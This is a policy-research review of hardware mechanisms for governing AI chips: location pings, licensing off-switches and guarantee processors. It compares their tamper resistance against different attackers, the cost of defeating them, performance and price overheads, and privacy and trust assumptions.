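The five-year verdicts make pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty of the technology and the secrecy of armed forces, but they also assume a sustained effort that states may not make. A government should therefore read the "yes" as a judgment of what investment could achieve, not as a forecast that the system will exist in 2030.

### Listing the requirements first

O'Gara and colleagues describe how each mechanism might work, how someone might attack it and what researchers still need to find out, but they do not rank the mechanisms. Their paper came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It starts from four requirements for large-scale AI computing: authorities must be able to control access to it, outsiders must be able to verify claims about it, it must withstand sophisticated attacks, and it must protect privacy.

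AI chips in large clusters break often enough that owners have to replace them, but a fixed set accepts only the chips on its original list. O'Gara and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a secure way to add a replacement. Without one, an honest owner gradually loses capacity, but allowing replacements gives an attacker a new way to add unauthorised chips. An engineer can see from this question what needs fixing, whereas a single feasibility grade would show only that the fixed set has a problem.

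They also describe an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip would check the identity of any chip it exchanged data with and refuse to connect to more than a permitted number. An authority could later raise or lower the cap. An adjustable cap would handle changing rules and broken chips better, but attackers could try to forge the message that changes it.

Leaving out the ranking was reasonable at that stage. O'Gara and colleagues say that technical researchers cannot foresee every use governments might find for these mechanisms or decide which uses will be desirable. They prefer to offer a set of tools that policymakers can adopt or ignore, which makes flexible designs more valuable. But a policymaker with a limited budget cannot tell from a list of open questions which one to fund first.

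### Why the favourites change

The guarantee processor would rank last among options for BIS to use next year, because it needs new hardware and a secure enclosure and does much more than is necessary to catch a smuggler. According to rebuilding.tech, export-control features should reveal whether chips have moved to a restricted region, reached a prohibited user or served a prohibited purpose, and then make those chips less useful. A location check with occasional visits covers much of the detection.

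The extra complexity of a guarantee processor can be more useful under a treaty. Two rivals may know where each other's declared data centres are but still need confidential proof that neither has exceeded a training limit, under rules that they may later change. The guarantee processor could meet these needs, so Ansari suggests using existing chip counters for near-term domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors where international agreements need greater assurance.

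That is a reason to develop the design, but it doesn't show that the design is ready to use. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), a report on the design itself, expresses confidence that some version is technically feasible. It leaves open whether engineers can make one secure enough without greatly reducing performance per dollar. An export-control study could therefore be right to rank the guarantee processor last for use next year, and a treaty study could be right to rank it first for research.

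An exporter may like remote disablement because it could stop a smuggled chip by withholding the chip's licence. Ansari scores the mechanism as a strong fit for bilateral enforcement but gives it only a single plus for a treaty, because many states would refuse to let one foreign government switch off their computers. Requiring several governments to agree might help, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and it would be slower to stop a smuggler.

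Even inspection ranks differently under a treaty, though it was never more cost-effective than pings in CSET's simulations. A BIS officer may have to travel to another country to look for a few missing chips among many legitimate ones. Treaty inspectors would visit data centres in countries that had agreed to admit them, and on one visit they could count chips, check cables and collect records of what the chips had computed. CSET's simulations counted only diverted chips, so they did not measure the value of checking cables or collecting records.

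## How is robustness to tampering judged?

The term "tamper-proof" is only meaningful when the attacker is specified. A smuggler who wants to unlock a few hundred chips has a much smaller budget than a government that wants to escape a treaty, so a lock that stops the smuggler might only delay the government.

O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant" relative to the attacker. They call a protection tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to tamper with it, and tamper-resistant if tampering costs more than some, but not all, of those attackers can afford. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof in a study of smuggling and tamper-resistant in a study of treaties, if the two studies consider different attackers. CSET's security criterion depends on the attacker in the same way.

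The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) warned that it is impossible to guarantee a system against a dedicated, resourceful adversary who organises the attack like an industrial operation. A robustness rating can also go out of date even if the chip stays the same, because attackers' equipment improves. O'Gara and colleagues report that the instruments for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper, and chipmakers need similar instruments to find faults in their own products. Shrinking circuits make it harder for attackers to find security features, but also make it harder for defenders to find weaknesses deliberately hidden in the chip.

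### Who is the attacker?

In January 2024 CNAS distinguished three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind discovery:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to hide what they are doing.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

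CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, which could include an otherwise respectable company.

Ansari instead divides attackers into three tiers by who they are and what they can do. The lowest tier is commercial companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. They would mostly look for flaws in firmware or disguise their workloads rather than open up chips, and Ansari thinks existing techniques such as secure boot could in principle stop them. The middle tier is well-resourced non-state groups operating in permissive countries, which could attack the hardware itself, but only selectively.

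States are in the top tier because they can use specialised laboratories to take chips apart and study them. But Ansari considers it economically implausible for a state to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is that a state plants a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would contain it.

A rater needs both schemes because the same attacker can behave very differently in different circumstances. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) work through several cases for the guarantee processor. They expect a company under domestic regulation to cheat secretly and involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. They may underestimate the number of employees, since they also note that Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens.

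A state that pretends to keep a treaty also has to hide its tampering, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work. If it openly breaks the treaty, it could assign thousands and would no longer need to hide. The state is in Ansari's top tier in both cases, while CNAS's setting changes from covert to open.

### When are seals and inspections enough?

How much protection a chip needs depends largely on the setting. Tamper-evident hardware is suitable when attackers fear discovery and someone will look for the evidence, but it will not deter a government that has openly left a treaty. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient if a guarantee processor only has to verify what a developer has done. If the processor must also enforce rules about future activity, they want a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules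 or copy the secret keys.

A rough match between the two schemes and the levels of protection looks like this:

| Setting | Likely attackers | Protection that could be enough | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Companies avoiding fees or paperwork | Well-enforced secure boot and signed firmware | Occasional |
| Covertly adversarial | Companies, well-funded groups or states that want to appear compliant | Tamper-evident hardware | Essential |
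| Openly adversarial | States that have left an agreement, or buyers whom inspectors cannot reach | Tamper-responsive hardware, as close to tamper-proof as possible | Probably unavailable |

Smuggling does not always belong in the middle row. A reseller in Malaysia has to hide from inspectors, but a buyer in China who already has the chips may have little to fear from American officials and could tamper with them openly, even with far less money than a state. A mechanism can be less tamper-resistant if it only has to expose the reseller than if it has to keep the chips locked once the buyer has them.

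Inspections work well against covert attackers because inspectors need to find only one altered chip. Suppose an owner has altered 500 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, and inspectors examine 100 at random. They have a more than 99% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Even if they miss the signs of tampering half the time, they have about a 92% chance of detecting at least one. But if the owner has altered only ten chips, the chance of picking one falls to about 10%.

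Failing to detect tampering with ten chips might not matter under a limit on training, because ten chips are too few to train a large model. It would matter if one of them held the weights of a valuable model. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing sensitive data may require breaking into only one device, while escaping a licensing rule may require altering thousands or millions. They also warn that an owner could report a small number of altered chips as lost. Inspectors would therefore need a limit on how many chips can go missing before they investigate.

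Seals do not have to be perfect to be useful. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do so across a large fraction of a data centre undetected. They suggest combining seals with video cameras, which most data centres already have.

Inspections can substitute for stronger hardware, and CNAS describes the reverse, in which tamper-proof chips make physical inspections less necessary. A robustness rating should therefore specify how often inspectors will visit and what they may examine. Ansari's standard for states, that an attack should leave evidence, also depends on those states continuing to admit inspectors.

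Tamper-responsive hardware can act without an inspector, but false alarms can trigger it. If 100,000 chips each averaged one false alarm per century, and every alarm permanently disabled the chip, owners would lose about 1,000 chips a year. The sensors also need power while a chip is switched off or in transit. If the hardware responds only by erasing keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly report that it is intact, so that somebody can investigate any device that stops reporting.

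### What does it cost to defeat each chip?

Budgets and levels of protection are easier to compare if a rater turns them into a cost per chip:

Cost per chip = F/N + m

F is the one-off cost of working out how to defeat the mechanism, N is the number of chips, and m is the cost of the work on each chip.

Suppose the one-off cost F is $10 million and the cost per chip m is $2,000. An attacker with 1,000 chips pays $12,000 per chip in total, while an attacker with 100,000 chips pays $2,100. If an unlocked chip is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the mechanism deters the small operation but not the large one. The attack breaks even at 1,250 chips, where the one-off cost is $8,000 per chip and the total is $10,000.

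Now compare that mechanism, A, with another, B, that is cheaper to defeat the first time but takes more work on each chip:

| Mechanism | One-off cost (F) | Work per chip (m) | Cost per chip for 1,000 chips | Cost per chip for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $2,000 | $12,000 | $2,100 |
| B | $1 million | $11,000 | $12,000 | $11,010 |

B is better against large-scale evasion, because unlocking each chip costs more than the unlocked chip is worth, however many chips the attacker has. A rater who considered only the small operation would score A and B the same, and one who looked only at the cost of the first successful attack would prefer A. A single grade for robustness does not show this difference, so raters should report the one-off cost and the cost per chip separately.

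Inspections add the risk of punishment to the attacker's costs. If altering 100,000 chips with mechanism A carried an 80% chance of a $1 billion fine, the expected fine would be $8,000 per chip. The total cost per chip would rise from $2,100 to $10,100, and the large operation would no longer be profitable. An attacker in an openly adversarial setting would ignore the fine, so the same inspections would add nothing to its costs.

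The formula also helps explain which attacks designers should worry about most. A firmware flaw may be expensive to find, but using it on another chip could cost almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne ask for protection against attacks that leave the hardware intact, because such attacks scale easily, but only for resistance to attacks that break into the hardware. A weakness planted at the factory also scales easily, since the attacker pays for it once and gets it in every chip.

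Petrie's embedded off-switch is designed to raise both the one-off cost of developing an attack and the cost of carrying it out on each chip. Each chip has thousands of small circuits, and an attacker would have to overcome most of them without damaging the chip, which increases the work per chip. Using several independently designed kinds of circuit would increase the one-off cost, because a flaw in one kind might not exist in the others. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and the main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If the project spent its whole budget on research, it would spend $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips but only $1,000 per chip for a million. For very large numbers of chips, the design therefore has to rely mainly on the work per chip.

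However, none of those circuits would help if someone stole the key that signs the licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one stolen key does not unlock them all.

Designers can also reduce the number of chips over which an attacker spreads the one-off cost of developing an attack. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation. If new generations arrive about every two years, attackers would have to start again each time.

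Large enclosures reduce the work an attacker must do per chip, because opening one gives access to everything inside. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so an enclosure that cost $144,000 to open would add only $2,000 per chip to the attacker's costs. However, Petrie and Aarne expect an enclosure around a whole server or rack to be quicker to develop than one around each chip.

### How strong is the evidence?

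Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best secure enclosures, but they find it difficult to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional one. That cost is the most important number in the formula, and without it nobody can tell whether a state could afford to unlock ten chips or 100,000.

The best enclosures protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the enclosures are secure, because little is public about how the devices resist tampering and a government that defeated one would probably keep it secret.

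An AI chip is also much harder to enclose because it can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tampering concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips.

The security features already in AI chips mostly address threats other than physical tampering. Ansari notes that confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments, generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The H100's features were meant for clouds where several customers share hardware and the cloud company guards the building. Such features can also fail within their intended scope, and Ansari cites repeated vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, as a warning.

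*BARE-AI* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks that corrupt an AI model's stored weights, also excludes invasive physical attacks from its scope, because they defeat any hardware that is not tamper-resistant. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise cautions that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside. A rater should not credit a commercial feature with resisting attacks that its makers did not design it to stop.

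The more ambitious designs, still unbuilt, do take physical attackers into account. However, Petrie keeps the circuits of an embedded off-switch very small to save space, and Ansari doubts they would have room for the defences that smart cards have needed. A guarantee processor can concentrate its defences in one enclosure, but this creates a single point of failure.

Claims about these designs can also become stronger as other papers repeat them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the guarantee processor's design as robust against tampering even by states. That is a reasonable goal, but Petrie and Aarne's own assessment of current enclosures does not support it as a present capability. A scorecard that relied on the later paper could rate the design too highly.

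### What fingerprinting has shown

Tee and Happel provide some experimental evidence on the narrower problem of how a location check can confirm that the right chip replied. Their fingerprint, which would replace the chip's secret key, relies on tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model. Outside chip governance, *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used small differences in speed to distinguish identical graphics processors through a web browser, which could help websites track visitors.

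In Tee and Happel's method, different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip and forms the fingerprint. Someone records a set of fingerprints for each chip before sale. Later, a server sends an unpredictable number that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner cannot reuse an old result.

Tee and Happel ran the test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, ten times per chip with each of two starting numbers, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

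These figures show only how well the method recognises genuine chips, because nobody in the experiment tried to imitate one as a dishonest owner might. Tee and Happel say the method is secure only if an owner cannot produce the right fingerprint in time without access to the real chip, and they expect that showing this would take several rounds of adversarial testing. They also have to find out whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature. A method that distinguishes 24 chips may be unable to tell some pairs apart among hundreds of thousands.

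Timing could be an even bigger obstacle. Each fingerprinting run took about 2.9 seconds, whereas a location check depends on milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate could be uncertain by up to 4,350 kilometres, roughly the distance from Singapore to Beijing. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that an owner must not be able to shorten it. Until they show both, fingerprinting is a promising replacement for one vulnerable part of a location check, but it does not justify a high robustness rating for the whole check.

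### Is imperfect protection good enough?

Scher and Thiergart judge robustness against the most capable states, with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They want verification and enforcement to make breaking an agreement several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that normally took 100 days would then last more than 27 years. They think existing chips are probably insecure against such attackers, partly because the chips do not appear to have been tested extremely rigorously.

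Petrie and Aarne would accept a weaker standard, under which cheating costs most actors more than they gain in most circumstances. Ansari takes a similar view of companies and non-state groups. This standard makes sense for a smuggler, whose gain is roughly the price of the chips. It is harder to apply to a state that expects advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage, since no realistic cost per chip may be high enough to deter it.

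Petrie and Aarne support their standard with the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say raised the cost of secret violations through impromptu inspections. The example is poor because the convention never created a standing inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining. The standard may still be right, but a government can want a forbidden weapon badly enough to accept great cost and risk.

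Scher and Thiergart see some value in weaker measures, especially in combination. If two independent checks each miss 20% of violations, 4% escape both. But if both checks rely on the same secret key, someone who obtains the key may defeat both. A scorecard that rates each mechanism separately cannot show whether they share a weakness like this.

CNAS would start with imperfect mechanisms and strengthen them over time. Its January 2024 report suggests first adding simple operating licences through firmware, as an extra precaution on chips already planned for export to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would come next, followed by progress towards tamper-proof ones. The report also proposes a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in current AI chips, which could supply some of the missing evidence about the cost of an attack. In December 2024, CNAS still thought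 that existing mechanisms needed significant hardening against well-resourced attackers.

Starting early makes most sense when the mechanism adds to existing controls. If a lock fails on a chip that the United States would have exported anyway, the government loses little beyond the cost of the lock, as long as it has not cut back inspections. But if officials approved the sale only because of the lock, its failure gives the buyer a chip that the controls would otherwise have blocked.

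CNAS recommends offering chipmakers looser export restrictions in return for better security features. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before they roll back export controls, and to want several layers of defence even then.

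## How are performance overhead and added cost estimated?

Stronger protection usually costs more, and it may also slow the chip down. A single grade for cost can hide where the burden falls, because a mechanism that takes up almost no room on a chip may still be expensive to test, run or sell. Six kinds of cost behave differently enough to separate:

| Cost | What it depends on | Who pays first |
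|---|---|---|
| Chip area | Number and size of the circuits added to each chip | Chip designer |
| Lost speed | Delays inside the chip or in its connections | Chip owner |
| Design and testing | New circuits, firmware and security reviews | Chip designer |
| Running the system | Servers, licences, records and staff | Regulator, chip designer or contractor |
| Inspections | Number of sites, distance and false alarms | Regulator or exporter, plus the data centre that hosts the visit |
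| Lost sales | Buyers who refuse the chip and officials who deny licences | Chip designer |

Whoever first pays for a mechanism may pass the cost on. Nvidia, for example, can raise its prices or leave some of the work to its customers. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. A Malaysian neocloud would have to use the tool and be ready for BIS audits, while an American competitor would not.

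A mechanism can also make money for a chipmaker. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Limiting such connections could push those customers towards Nvidia's data-centre chips, which would be a gain for Nvidia and a cost to the customers.

### What does 0.5% of a chip mean?

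Petrie estimates how much of a chip an embedded off-switch would use. Each security block needs a circuit to check the signature on a licence, and compact versions of that circuit have about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors. The other parts of the block are small, so Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks, the calculation is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

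An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and 400 million is 0.5% of that.

The result is a share of the chip's transistors, though Petrie treats it as a share of the chip's area. The two can differ because transistors in memory usually sit closer together than those in logic circuits, and wiring takes up space too. If the blocks were half as dense as the rest of the chip, they would cover 1% of it. The 40,000 also excludes the circuits needed to carry requests out of the blocks and licences back in.

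Blocks that take up little of a chip's area can still be expensive to add, especially if the chip sells in small numbers. Suppose, using prices invented for illustration, that the silicon in a chip costs $300. Even blocks taking up 1% of the area would add only about $3 to that. Design and testing could easily cost more. If they cost $20 million, that would add $20 per chip over a production run of a million, or $200 per chip over a run of 100,000.

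A security block's area is even less useful for estimating its effect on speed. A chip's clock can run only as fast as its slowest signal path allows. At 2 gigahertz, signals have 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to complete each step. If a single security block added 10 picoseconds to the slowest path, the whole chip would run about 2% slower. The same delay on a path with at least 10 picoseconds to spare would not slow the chip.

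Petrie therefore suggests putting the blocks where the circuit has time to spare, but each block must also control something the chip cannot work without. Designers would have to find thousands of places that meet both conditions. The gate count comes from an existing circuit design, but the slowdown remains a guess until engineers work through the layout of a complete AI chip.

### What would hardening and licensing add?

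Petrie suggests protecting the blocks from attack with detectors for sudden voltage changes and spare copies of the counter that holds each block's allowance, both of which would add to the total number of transistors. Placing security circuits beside the logic they control would make tampering riskier but give designers less freedom to arrange the chip.

Adding other kinds of block would take more space. Petrie calculates that tens of thousands of blocks using AES, a standard encryption method, would fit in less than 1% of a modern chip. Together with the original 10,000 blocks, they could take up nearly 1.5%. Engineers would have to design and test each kind separately, so the one-off cost could grow faster than the area the blocks take up.

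Another variant avoids random numbers, whose quality is hard to verify. Instead, it permanently changes one bit of memory each time it uses a licence. Daily licences over five years would require about 2,000 bits per block, or 20 million bits for 10,000 blocks. Writing those bits also takes a higher voltage than the chip's ordinary circuits use.

The blocks would continue to add costs after the sale. Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day when checking that licences are unlikely to repeat. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the licensing authority would have to issue 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 per second. Sending them would be manageable, since at 64 bytes per signature each chip would receive only about 1.3 megabytes a day. But the authority would have to sign at that rate with the keys it most needs to protect, and Petrie would like several parties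 to cooperate in using them.

Restarts could be worse, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. After a power cut, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need a billion new licences. An authority that could sign only 230,000 per second would take more than 70 minutes to supply them, even if nobody else needed any. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that chips can keep working during a network outage, but a restart would still wipe them. The authority could buy more signing capacity or let one signature cover many blocks, though the second option would probably make the blocks more complicated.

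The blocks would also have to be extremely reliable for the off-switch to be acceptable. Petrie expects a fault in any part of the chip to spoil the overall computation, so an honest owner needs every block to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping on a given day, about 1% of chips would have a fault that day, or about 1,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. The real failure rate might be far lower.

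### What would it cost to check locations?

For location checks, most of the spending is outside the chip. In 2024, Brass and Aarne of IAPS estimated that a ping-based system using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which appears in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is much higher. It calls for 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year:

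100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

If "several years" means four, the later estimate is $10 million to $50 million, compared with less than $1 million in the earlier estimate. The earlier budget would pay for only ten servers at the later price.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the task. The 2024 paper distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower task of showing that it is not in a restricted country. The narrower task suits export controls and should need fewer servers.

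The price of a server could explain the rest. In a design note, IAPS suggests renting existing servers from cloud companies, which would be much cheaper than installing new ones. A budget of $1 million for 100 servers over four years allows at most $2,500 per server per year, even with nothing spent on staff. Small rented machines might fit that budget, but the operator would also have to know exactly where each one was and trust its clock.

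The number of servers depends on how accurate the system has to be. The IAPS note cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 kilometres with 80 landmark servers in Europe, and similar research that used 450 in the United States. At $25,000 per server per year, those networks would cost $2 million and $11.25 million a year. The researchers measured the accuracy figures on networks built for purposes other than locating AI chips, and the costs are estimates that apply an assumed price to those networks.

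Covering the whole world as densely as the American experiment would take far more than 500 servers. Export enforcement needs fewer because accuracy matters most near the borders of restricted countries. IAPS would concentrate servers there and in places that legally import many chips.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less precise option, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This could reduce the need for landmark servers. It would detect one system leaving the group, but not a smuggler moving the whole group together.

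CSET's 2026 report gives a range of 39 to 500 landmark servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a commentary critical of the Chip Security Act. At $25,000 each, the servers would cost $975,000 to $12.5 million a year. Even the smallest network would use up almost all of the 2024 budget in its first year, unless the servers were cheaper.

CSET's ranking of pings above inspections, which Feldgoise described to Tavenner, held in every scenario CSET simulated, so it is more dependable than any single cost estimate. The ranking still comes from a model, and it could be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistake.

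A cheaper way of signing the chip's replies could weaken the system. R Street Institute reports that CSET considered signing in software, firmware and hardware. Software was the cheapest and least secure, while hardware was the most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. R Street Institute objects that firmware signing would create a new way to attack the trusted execution environment, and that attackers could also try to overload the landmark servers. In IAPS's design, an ordinary processor relays the messages, so the AI chip does not need its own internet connection. This reduces the risk to the trusted execution environment but does not remove it. A realistic budget should therefore include security testing and spare server capacity.

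### Who pays for false alarms and paperwork?

The servers cost little per chip when they cover many chips. A network that cost $12.5 million a year and covered a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year. Investigating suspicious results could add a similar amount. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of those chips each month, investigators would have to clear 12,000 false alarms a year. At $500 each, this would cost $6 million, more than twice the annual cost of a 100-server network.

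IAPS proposes an inexpensive way to reduce false alarms. Each landmark server would typically send 20 pings in a row and use the fastest reply, since temporary congestion can only slow a reply down. The system would flag a chip only if suspicious results continued for hours or days. Owners would have to open their firewalls to the pings, and the operator would have to recalibrate the servers as internet routes changed, so the system would need some ongoing work even when nothing went wrong.

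*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office, which tells Congress how proposed laws would affect the federal budget, covers the cost to the government. It estimates that BIS would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031 on the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports.

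The $12 million does not include the cost to exporters of implementing the mechanisms. CBO notes that the bill might lead BIS to require site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. These could have very different costs, so compliance costs depend largely on regulations that BIS has not yet written.

CBO also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. That estimate covers only companies that do not need an export licence but would have to give BIS information on request. It leaves out what location checks would cost exporters of advanced chips, who already need licences, because the law does not count new licence conditions as mandates. Those costs could exceed $214 million a year.

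### How much slower would the chips run?

A location check should barely slow an AI chip, because the chip only has to sign messages and can do other work while it waits for a reply.

The effect of confidential computing, which attested workload reports would ideally use, is harder to summarise. Anyone with a suitable chip can measure the slowdown by running the same job with the protection on and off. But the result depends on the job, because the main delay comes from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the protected area. A simple approximation is:

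Extra running time = f × (k − 1)

Here f is the share of the original running time that the job spends moving data over the protected connection, and k is how many times longer those transfers take with encryption.

No single percentage can describe the overhead of confidential computing in general, because it depends on how much time a workload spends transferring data. Suppose, for illustration, that encryption makes transfers take three times as long. A large model that spends 2% of its time on transfers would take 4% longer to finish a job, while a smaller model that spends 20% would take 40% longer. The real delay could be lower if the chip can compute while it waits for data.

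Overhead also depends on the number of chips. A model that fits on one chip mostly exchanges data with the server's ordinary processor. When a model runs on many chips, the chips must also exchange results with each other, and the delay depends on whether that traffic is encrypted and how fast the encryption is. A test on one chip cannot measure this delay. A useful benchmark would therefore specify the model, the length of its inputs and outputs, the number of chips, and which connections were encrypted.

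Nobody has built a guarantee processor, so there are no comparable measurements for it. It would have to keep up with all the data going in and out of the AI chip. If an AI chip exchanged 900 gigabytes per second but its guarantee processor could handle only 600, transfers would take 1.5 times as long. If transfers originally took 20% of the running time and the chip could not compute while waiting, the job would take 10% longer. A faster guarantee processor could avoid that delay, but it would probably cost more and use more power.

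Added cost and slowdown need to be considered together because both raise the cost per job. If a guarantee processor added 5% to the cost of owning and running a chip and made each job take 10% longer, the cost per job would rise by 15.5% (1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155). A cheaper processor could raise the cost per job by more if it caused a longer delay.

A small slowdown in one data centre does not show that the same mechanism would work well in another, where the network may be designed differently. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between components so that a developer can prove which chips belong to a cluster. They note that developers use different chips and arrange their networks differently, so a mechanism has to work with many configurations.

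If a sealed enclosure could remove only 1,080 of a chip's 1,200 watts of heat, the owner would have to run the chip more slowly or pay for better cooling. The enclosure would also complicate repairs. If it protected 72 chips and one failed, the owner might have to choose between leaving that chip broken and opening an enclosure designed to erase its keys.

Small slowdowns are expensive in large data centres. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the largest ones under construction will cost billions of dollars and contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Losing 1% of the useful capacity of a $5 billion data centre would waste about $50 million of investment, as much as the highest cost estimate for four years of landmark servers worldwide.

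### Could lost sales be the largest cost?

Lost sales could be an even larger cost, and they are the hardest to estimate. CBO expects officials to deny more export licences under the Chip Security Act, but its $12 million estimate does not include chipmakers' lost sales. Other customers who qualify for a licence might still choose a different supplier because they do not want a foreign government to track their chips.

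If a chipmaker exports a million chips a year at $30,000 each, its export sales total $30 billion. Losing 1% of those sales would reduce its revenue by $300 million a year, 24 times the highest annual estimate for the servers. Its profit would fall by less, because it could make fewer chips and might sell some elsewhere.

Location checks could also preserve sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could make the United States less likely to extend export controls to more countries. If that preserved 1% of the same chipmaker's sales, the company would keep $300 million in revenue. Whether location checks would reduce or preserve the chipmaker's sales therefore depends mostly on how governments and buyers respond, which no one can predict from an engineering estimate. A chipmaker's own forecast deserves some caution because the company has a reason to emphasise the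 sales it might lose.

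## How are privacy exposure and trust assumptions assessed?

Some of the customers who might refuse a chip with a governance mechanism would worry about what other people could learn from it. Others would worry about what other people could do to it. Few studies score either concern. Avellar compares how intrusive the methods are, but most of the useful material is in discussions of how someone might abuse a particular design. Two questions make the designs easier to compare:

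- What information leaves the chip, and who sees it?
- Who could abuse or break the system by acting dishonestly?

The first question is about privacy exposure, and the second is about trust assumptions. The table gives answers for four designs in their basic form, without any of the proposed remedies.

| Design | Data revealed | Key holder | Operator | Who can switch the chip off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
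| Ping-based location verification | The chip's identity and rough location | The chip holds its own signing key | Whoever runs the landmark servers | Nobody, unless the chip has to confirm its location to keep working |
| Offline licensing | The chip's identity and roughly how long it has been running | A regulator holds the key that signs licences | The regulator, perhaps with the chipmaker delivering licences | Whoever holds the licence key, by not renewing |
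| Attested workload reports | Whatever the report covers, from total computation to training data | The chip holds its own signing key | The owner produces reports and a regulator or treaty partner checks them | Nobody, unless a licence depends on the reports |
| Guarantee processor | Signed claims, for example that training stayed below a limit | The processor holds its own key; the owner, a regulator or a group of states signs its rules | The owner | Whoever signs firmware updates, if the processor requires them |

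The chipmaker has power in every row because it normally approves the software that the chip will run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six ways for rival states to check each other, suggests that the state doing the checking may be able to take over this approval. That state would then hold the power instead of the chipmaker.

A dishonest chipmaker, or one under a secret government order, could approve software that leaks data or disables chips. It could do this even if the chips had no governance mechanism, so a rater should count only the extra trust that a mechanism requires.

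### What leaves the chip

An ordinary ping reveals a chip's maximum distance from a landmark server. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could reveal less by delaying its reply until the ping only just confirms that it is in the permitted region. A chip 300 kilometres from the server could in theory reply within 2 milliseconds, but if it waited until 12 milliseconds had passed, the ping would show only that it was within 1,800 kilometres. Alternatively, the chip could ping the server anonymously, calculate its own location and release only a signed statement that it is in an allowed area.

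A server very close to the data centre could locate the chip much more precisely, so privacy depends partly on where the operator puts the servers. The full set of replies is also more sensitive than any single one. If 100,000 identified chips reply from the same area, the operator learns the approximate size of a data centre, and if they all stop replying, it learns that something has happened there.

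Offline licensing can reveal less. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, a licence contains only the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a 2-gigahertz chip about 5.8 days. A regulator that issued these licences one at a time would learn roughly how long the chip had been switched on, but nothing about what it had computed. Licences that lasted ten times as long would reveal less about when the chip was on, but a stolen chip could then keep running for up to 58 days.

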